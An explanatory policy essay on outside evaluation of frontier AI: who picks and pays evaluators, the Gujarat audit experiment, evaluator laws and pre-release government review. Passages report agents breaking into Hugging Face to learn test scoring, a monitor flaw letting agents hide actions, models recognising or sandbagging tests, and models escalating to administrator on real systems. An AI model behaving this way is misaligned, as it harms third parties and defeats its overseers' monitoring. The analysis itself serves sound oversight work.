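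Readers can check much less of this work than of the October review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings. Other experts might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, but they cannot see it.

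Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason to keep some technical details secret, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding them. Only METR and Anthropic can see whether the redactions went further than safety required.

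Outside evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI gave outsiders deep access but set much tighter terms for publishing. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They would have been unlikely to find it by reading a written risk report. The public got a broad summary of the 61 pages of findings that OpenAI received. OpenAI told the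 evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish.

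| Evaluation | What the evaluators could see | What the company could control |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Code, documents and some technical staff | Could redact the public summary; the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
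| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Most internal systems | No veto over findings; can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the risk report | Must approve publication |

The METR team's terms go well beyond the rights Anthropic proposed for evaluators in June, but they depend on Anthropic's continued consent. When Amodei announced the plan in September, he compared it to the way government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff for this role and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because no law stops Anthropic from asking METR to leave after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't do that to its supervisor.

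### Inquiries after an incident

An incident investigator has an easier question to answer than a risk reviewer: how and why did something that has already happened occur? In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating and that many had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

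If, as METR's explanation implies, agents will break into another company's systems to find out how a test is scored, the problem is partly in how developers train and contain agents. Protecting the answers better might have been enough if the agents had mainly been trying to steal them.

Inquiries like this depend on records of what the agents did and wrote, but Anthropic's June proposal includes no right to logs. Companies would have to report critical incidents to the government within 15 days, but the evaluator would have no specific right to investigate them.

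### Models that suspect a test

Even an evaluator with full access can only observe how a model behaves under test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in those tests much weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result.

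Suppose Heron breaks a safety rule in 2% of tasks when it thinks the work is real, and never when it suspects a test. Evaluators give it 1,000 tasks, and it suspects a test in 960 of them. They can expect 0.8 violations in the other 40, which is a rate of 0.08% across all 1,000 tasks. If Heron never suspects a test in ordinary use, its violation rate there is 2%, or 25 times higher. The evaluators also have a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of seeing no violations.

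Models might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, a possibility raised in Anthropic's August report. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a person could instruct a model to do this, or the model could do it on its own to improve its chances of being released or to face less monitoring. Anthropic also conceded that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

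Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test itself. OpenAI was surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still helpful for comparing models. But applying a danger threshold requires a rough estimate of how often a model will misbehave. An evaluator deciding whether Heron is safe enough to release can't get that estimate from a ranking that puts it ahead of its predecessor.

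Evaluators may not be able to solve this soon. In a post on Redwood Research's blog, the author was unsure whether current assessment techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries more generally that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor can already check whether a company ran a promised test. Judging whether the result means the model is safe still depends heavily on expert opinion, so the public needs to see as much of the evidence as possible.

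### The security risk of outside testing

Evaluators sometimes have to switch off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse, so that they can find out how dangerous it can be. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that models in such tests may probe beyond the environment meant to contain them.

In a securities filing on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that four AI models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, summarising the company's account, reports that an evaluation partner had misconfigured the tests and left the models connected to the open internet, although their instructions indicated that they had no internet access. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one,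 an early model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. That is only partly reassuring, because carrying out an assigned task was enough to cause a real break-in. The company suspended some evaluations, temporarily stopped many others that gave models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. According to a hostile opinion column in The Blaze, *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), it also brought in METR for eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations' systems.

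Attackers can also target the evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it described both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The March theft could have had much worse consequences if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

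Anthropic would require evaluators with this kind of access to have security in proportion to the damage a leak or misuse could do. That is reasonable, although a large firm could meet the requirement more easily than a small nonprofit. The alternative is to keep the model on the company's premises. In the OpenAI pilot, the visiting researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. This makes theft less likely, but the company then controls the machines, the rooms and much of what the evaluators can take away as evidence.

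## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

Frontier AI companies mostly choose their own outside evaluators, pay any fee, and decide whether to work with them again. This gives evaluators a conflict of interest, because a client may not want them back after an unfavourable report. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

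An evaluator can give in to that pressure without lying, for instance by interpreting uncertain results in the company's favor when a model like Heron scores just under a danger threshold.

### What an honest report can cost

Some invented figures show how the incentives work. An evaluator charges Heron's maker $2 million a year, of which $500,000 is profit. It expects to keep the client for four more years and earn another $2 million in profit. After this year's review, it believes the risk is higher than the company claims.

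If the evaluator publishes that view, there is a 40% chance that the company will hire someone else, for an expected cost of $800,000 (0.4 × $2 million). If the evaluator endorses the company's rating instead, there is a 5% chance that someone will later show the rating was too lenient, which would cost the evaluator $6 million in lost business and legal bills. That expected cost is $300,000 (0.05 × $6 million), so the evaluator can expect to lose $500,000 more by reporting honestly.

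Now suppose an outside body assigns evaluators to companies and fixes the fee in advance. A harsh report no longer affects the evaluator's future income, so its expected cost falls to zero. Leniency still costs $300,000, so honesty becomes the better choice, even though a lenient evaluator is no more likely to be caught than before.

A second team could also check the evaluator's work. If it repeats enough of that work to raise the chance of catching leniency to 20%, the expected cost of a lenient report rises to $1.2 million.

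| Who chooses the evaluator | Chance of catching leniency | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a lenient report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 5% | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| An outside body | 5% | $0 | $300,000 |
| The company | 20% | $800,000 | $1.2 million |
| An outside body | 20% | $0 | $1.2 million |

Checking seems to be enough even when the company chooses the evaluator, but that result is fragile because other developers can also read a harsh report. If a harsh report has a 20% chance of losing the evaluator a second client of the same value, its expected cost rises by $400,000, which makes it equal to that of a lenient report. There are only about five frontier developers, so lost clients are hard to replace.

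Even with assignment, Heron's maker could offer the lead reviewer a well-paid job. Any favour worth more than $300,000 would make leniency profitable again, and the company might gain far more than that from launching on time. Extra checking would raise the threshold to $1.2 million.

### The Gujarat trial

Economists tested a similar combination of assignment and checking on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

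Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private audit firms. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

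The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 to follow new rules and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. The colleges could not audit these plants, so they were not competing for the work. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

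The old system produced largely unreliable information. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, they found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

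The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

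Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because more truthful reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences. The regulator ordered closure warnings or utility disconnections in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

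Duflo and her co-authors tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the reform as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of each part. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. With a central fund alone, plants could still shop for a favourable auditor. With repeat measurements alone, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

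### How much this tells us about AI

Before the successful reform, plants chose their own auditors and nobody regularly checked the auditors' work. Under those conditions, certification, limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest.

Some evidence comes from credit rating, a market with fewer and better-known firms. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

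An AI risk reviewer's judgment is harder to check than a pollution reading. A second team can measure a factory's emissions soon after the first, but there is no equivalent measurement for a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely. METR's staff disagreed about some of their findings at Anthropic, so paying risk reviewers to agree with a second team could reward conventional opinions more than accurate ones.

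The market for AI evaluators is also much smaller than the one for auditors in Gujarat, where the regulator had certified dozens of firms. Choosing at random among two or three evaluators might make little difference. Changing evaluators often would also waste effort, because each new one needs time to understand the company's systems. Duflo and her co-authors suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

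There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. METR has a reputation to protect and has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning. Any bias is more likely to appear in small judgments that even the evaluator does not recognise as biased. The paper on the Gujarat trial cites research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The trial shows that changing the incentives can still make reports more truthful, at least where others can measure the facts. But an AI law that improved the reports without giving anyone the power to act on them might not make the models much safer.

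### What Anthropic and OpenAI would require

Under Anthropic's June framework, the developer would choose which evaluator to hire. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review would have to be free of major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would also have to certify their independence to qualify. The financial-interest rule would presumably stop an evaluator from owning shares in Anthropic, but not from earning a fee.

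The framework calls the resulting danger "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests several further remedies but does not require them.

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for an evaluator's financial dependence on the company it reviews. An evaluator's certificate of independence might list its funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. This would help a regulator or reader decide how far to trust a review, but the evaluator would still lose money if it lost the client.

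A cooling-off period would stop reviewers from taking a job at a company for some time after examining it. This would address the job offer to Heron's reviewer, which assignment and central funding would not prevent. But few people can do this work, and a long ban on joining the labs might deter some of them from becoming evaluators.

Licensing can exclude unqualified evaluators and gives the rest a licence they could lose. But like Gujarat's certificates, a licence does little to deter leniency unless someone checks the work. Anthropic also suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Good ratings could help honest evaluators find work, but a company that wanted an easy review could use the same ratings to find a lenient evaluator. The ratings would work better if they determined who was eligible for assignment. Anthropic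 also suggests that agencies could randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases.

Pooled funding, in which AI companies pay into a common fund, would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. But if each company still chose its own evaluator, evaluators would still have a reason to please companies. Assigning evaluators at random would take that choice away from the companies.

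Neither pooling funds nor assigning evaluators would remove all of the pressure Saurous described, because even an evaluator that takes no money from a lab needs the lab's cooperation to see its models and records. A law that assigned evaluators would also have to require companies to give them access.

Lawmakers could therefore enact everything Anthropic recommends as mandatory and still leave Heron's maker free to choose the most lenient qualified evaluator. One of the framework's optional enforcement powers would help somewhat by letting the government agency treat a review as a violation if the evaluator was not "sufficiently disinterested or qualified". But the agency would have to prove that a particular evaluator was unsuitable, which is harder than choosing a suitable one.

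OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI certify technical assessors but does not specify who would choose or pay them. Developers would hire their own compliance auditors. Khan points out that this creates the usual conflict of interest and that fixing it would take measures such as rotation and independent selection. The blueprint would also let CAISI give grants to new assessment organisations, which could make them less dependent on developers, but Khan warns that whoever awards the grants would influence which methods and assessors succeed.

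### The case for government evaluators

Khan also asks why the government should create a private assessment industry at all. The closest American model is FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use. It relies on accredited private assessors because there are too many assessments for the government to handle. But there are only about five frontier AI developers. If each published a risk report every six months, as Anthropic proposes, a government team would have about ten to review each year.

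Government staff would not depend on the companies for fees, and they could work more closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Khan thinks using them could also be faster than building a private industry from scratch. Her argument is strongest for a fixed schedule of reviews. She accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally. If it does, a mix of government and private assessors would be reasonable.

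Hiring would be difficult. The early draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the main constraint to be the cost of hiring experts, since AI companies can pay them more. Evaluators hired from those companies would also need cooling-off periods and rules barring them from cases involving their former employers.

A government can also be biased. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate AI, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Officials with such views might exclude capable evaluators on political grounds. Random assignment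 would limit their influence over which evaluator examined which company, but they could still control who got onto the list. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that control harder to abuse.

### California's evaluator laws

Outside auditing now has fairly broad support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo named it as one of the ideas that both large AI developers and safety advocates favour. Lawmakers have found it easier to agree that companies need auditors than to stop companies from choosing their own.

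California has started to regulate AI auditors. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News.

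The expert report that Newsom released on 18 November goes further. Besides an emergency shutdown power, it recommends mandatory independent testing, which legislators had dropped from SB 53. The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that were not independent or expert enough. The report also recommends that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire them. Of the state's 2026 proposals, this comes closest to the Gujarat design. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December.

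AI companies would apparently still pay their auditors, since Jefferson Public Radio reports that the panel wants a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. If officials assigned the work and set the fee, paying for it would give a company little influence over the result. The surcharge would give companies a reason to buy less auditing if they could still decide how much to buy.

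### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety frameworks. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on its findings. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

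The ban on payment by results would stop the crudest form of pressure. But Heron's evaluator risked losing future contracts rather than its current fee, and the bill would still let developers change verifiers.

Under this bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, although an inadequate safeguard might come to light only after a disaster.

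The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The text does not require a different organisation to do it, so the same verifier could repeat its own work, which would be a poor check on its leniency.

Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would accept this work if a single missed danger could bankrupt them. But immunity removes much of the financial cost of being too lenient, so the main remaining deterrent is losing the licence.

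Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this model of verification, wants verifiers to compete so that their methods improve faster than legislation. Competition could have that effect, but Gujarat's auditors also competed, and plants rewarded them for cheap, favourable reports. To guard against this, Fathom would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. That safeguard depends on the government finding weak work early, while developers can drop a verifier over an unwelcome report as soon as its contract ends.

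The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted some of its auditing provisions clarified, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office.

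### The White House deadline

The six companies in the White House accord are due to have auditors much sooner than any of these bills would require. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The auditors are supposed to assess whether the companies' controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Presumably, each company will choose its own. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors could start work before there is a settled standard to audit against.

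Because the accord is voluntary, a company that disliked its auditor's first report could hire a different one for the second.

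## Review before release: can the reviewer refuse, and what happens at the deadline

If an auditor working under the White House accord reports that a model is dangerous, its maker can release it anyway. Government review before release would change that only if the reviewer could refuse permission and an unfinished review didn't count as approval.

### Advice, a required pass and a licence

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's pre-release evaluation mandatory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model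 without penalty.

Suppose CAISI tests Heron, finds that ordinary users can get around its biology safeguards in an afternoon, and recommends a month's delay. Heron's maker could publish that finding, add a paragraph explaining why it disagrees, and launch the next morning.

OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would give a company with government customers some reason to wait when CAISI is running late. But the ban would not cover models that were evaluated and did badly, so Heron's maker could ignore CAISI's advice and still sell to the government.

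Hassabis's plan starts with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Once the tests have proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release. This requirement could cover models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download. A refusal before release matters most for open models, because a developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective. He also does not say whether the 30-day limit would still apply once passing became compulsory, or what would happen to a model whose tests were unfinished on day 30.

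Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a full licensing regime. Independent verification organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the outline Amodei published in November would also let the government block dangerous models.

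When a regulator acts promptly, being able to block a release has much the same effect as having to approve it. If the regulator does nothing, a company that needs approval has to wait, unless the law makes approval automatic after a certain time, while a company facing only a power to block can release its model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework that would require AI companies to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years, and to get federal approval for high-risk systems before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the framework, which is not yet a bill.

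### The case for a reviewer without a veto

An official who can refuse a model on safety grounds might also refuse it because of its answers about the president, or because its maker has fallen out with the government. If the evidence is classified, outsiders can't tell which reason was the real one. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan, who criticises much of the blueprint, accepts that preventing a lone government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim.

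OpenAI also wants to protect iterative deployment, in which a developer releases modest updates, watches how people use and misuse them, and makes corrections. If every update needed permission, developers might release changes in large batches, which would make each release harder to predict. This is a good argument for exempting minor updates, but a reviewer with a veto could exempt them too. OpenAI's plan includes thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and a licensing law could use them.

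The third argument is about democracy. OpenAI wants representative government to decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI, with CAISI supplying the facts. This has some merit, because a technical agency has no special authority over how much risk the public should accept. But under OpenAI's plan, Heron's maker would decide whether to release it, not an elected official, at least until Congress passed another law. An agency applying a danger threshold that Congress had approved would have a much better democratic claim to make that decision than a chief executive does.

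The worry about censorship is the strongest of these arguments. A law could reduce the danger by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, but these safeguards would help little if the officials hearing the appeal had the same political motives as those who refused the model.

### Khan's objection

A developer could reject CAISI's advice, but it would have to disclose that advice, which could damage its reputation, and it could be liable if the model later caused severe harm. Khan thinks this arrangement is workable for most risks but is the weakest part of the design for catastrophes. The developer could still release the model despite the evaluator's warning, and a court could impose liability only after a catastrophe such as a biological attack had happened.

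If Heron writes faulty software that leaks customer records, the customers can sue, and Heron's maker can pay them and repair the fault. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to listen to CAISI beforehand. The threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent for very large disasters, because a company with $200 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $200 billion one. Publishing the finding might also show attackers which model to try.

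Disclosure would still put some pressure on companies. A company that released a model against a public government warning would have to explain itself to customers, and a jury might later see the warning as evidence of recklessness. Most companies would probably follow the government's advice most of the time. The danger is that a company might ignore it, perhaps because a rival is about to launch.

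### Six models a month

Khan also objects that developers could release a model whenever CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

In a hypothetical example, six models arrive at the start of each month, and their reviews are due by the end of that month, but the agency can finish only four reviews a month. It takes the oldest models first and doesn't go back to a model once it is on sale. After six months, the agency has reviewed 24 of the 36 models whichever rule applies, and the rule determines what happens to the other 12.

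| What happens to a late model | Reviewed | Released unreviewed | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ships at the deadline | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| It gets one extra month, then ships | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| It waits for approval | 24 | 0 | 12 |

Under automatic release, two models ship unreviewed every month.

Most of the extension's benefit is temporary. In the first month, the agency finishes reviewing four models and holds over two. In the second, it finishes those two and two new ones, and holds over four. In the third, it finishes those four and holds over all six new arrivals. From the fourth month on, it can finish only four of the six models it has held over, so the other two reach the end of their extension and ship unreviewed. That is as many unreviewed releases a month as with no extension, and every model now takes up to two months instead of one.

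An extension works much better for a short rush. If six models arrive in the first month and three in each later month, the agency clears the backlog by the end of the third month, and no model ships unreviewed. Under automatic release, two would have shipped unreviewed in the first month.

Requiring developers to wait for approval keeps every unreviewed model off the market, but the queue keeps growing. The agency needs three months to review 12 models. After a year, 24 models would be in the queue, which would take six months to review, and developers would be planning their launches around the backlog.

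Suppose one model in twelve is dangerous and a review always detects the danger. Then three of the 36 models are dangerous, and on average two of them are among the 24 that the agency reviews. Under automatic release, the third goes on sale without a government check. If the agency can only advise, the other two may go on sale as well. Under an approval rule, the agency refuses two, and the third stays in the queue with 11 harmless models. Delaying 11 harmless models to stop a dangerous one is well worth it if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is a data leak.

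Under any of these rules, the agency could do better by quickly screening all six models and fully reviewing the four that look most dangerous. Hiring enough people to fully review all six would help more, but that depends on its budget.

Companies and officials would also adapt to whichever rule applies. If models are released automatically at the deadline, a developer that expects a bad review has a reason to submit just after its rivals, when the reviewer may be too busy to finish in time. If release requires approval, officials could block a model by leaving it in the queue, without having to defend a refusal.

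*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) disagrees with Khan and argues for release by default when time runs out. To keep restricting a model, the government would have to use a defined legal power and state its reasons. The two positions still overlap, since De Mooy would let officials stop a model they had reason to think dangerous if a law gave them the power. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't propose such a power, so under its plan a missed deadline would leave the decision entirely to the developer.

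One bill combines a strong reviewer with automatic release if the review misses its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The NSA could hold back Heron because of a bad finding, but not because a test was unfinished at the deadline. If its reviews took about as long as those in the example, a permanent shortage of staff would lead to the outcome in the middle row of the table.

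### Executive Order 14409

The US government began its own pre-release review in June 2026, without waiting for Congress. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" threatening America's lead over China. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

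Trump signed a very similar text, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* reports that the final version gave the government 30 days for its review, down from the 90 originally proposed. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold for counting a model as a "covered frontier model". The NSA would decide which models were covered. The benchmark does not measure biological risks, so a model with only biological risks could fall outside the scheme.

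Under the order, developers of covered models may volunteer them for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. The public could therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days, although some press reports described the testing period as a month before public release.

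The order rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether to build the 30 days into their product timetables.

The White House has decided to keep the review framework secret, according to De Mooy. The administration also reportedly told CAISI, days after the signing, to stop publishing its own assessments of models. De Mooy accepts that some testing details should be classified, but argues that the government can publish the threshold that triggers a review. Export-control rules have for decades listed thresholds such as encryption key length or processor speed, so a company can work out its obligations while the government's methods stay secret. A developer should likewise be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether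 the NSA will want to see it.

### The first release of GPT-5.6

The review's first widely noticed case came within weeks, when OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of US companies, apparently at the government's request. De Mooy says the gated rollout lasted two weeks. In her view, it showed that nobody had defined when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension or what would happen when the time ran out. The government's review had none of the three deadline rules in the table.

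A limited release is sensible in principle. Banks and power companies can use a model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals get hold of it, and the developer learns from real use. But it also gives the chosen companies a head start over their competitors. In early August about 100 organisations had access. The government had not published how it chose them, so a small firm or university lab had no criteria to meet, and it had no way to appeal.

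Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, had argued when Trump signed the order that it would amount to compulsory licensing. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June, he concluded that events had proved him right. The administration had first cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and then came the limits on GPT-5.6. (Ball prefaced the essay with a note that it was not OpenAI's view.)

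Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify for a release. Officials had no safety standard that would make them comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He expected them to refuse every company's request until they had a standard.

He also thought the delays would be expensive. Developers earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a two-week restriction takes up a tenth of it. The loss would be smaller if every competitor also had to wait, and larger if foreign developers didn't. Ball worried more about investment, because he thought nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved companies.

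Ball also did not think restricting access would necessarily make the models safer. Anthropic had launched Fable with very tight guardrails, and he argued that only large-scale public use could show which guardrails the company could safely loosen. He feared that restrictions would leave the most powerful models to the government and a few large companies, which already have a great deal of power. But he accepted that the administration's security concerns were legitimate.

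### Was it licensing?

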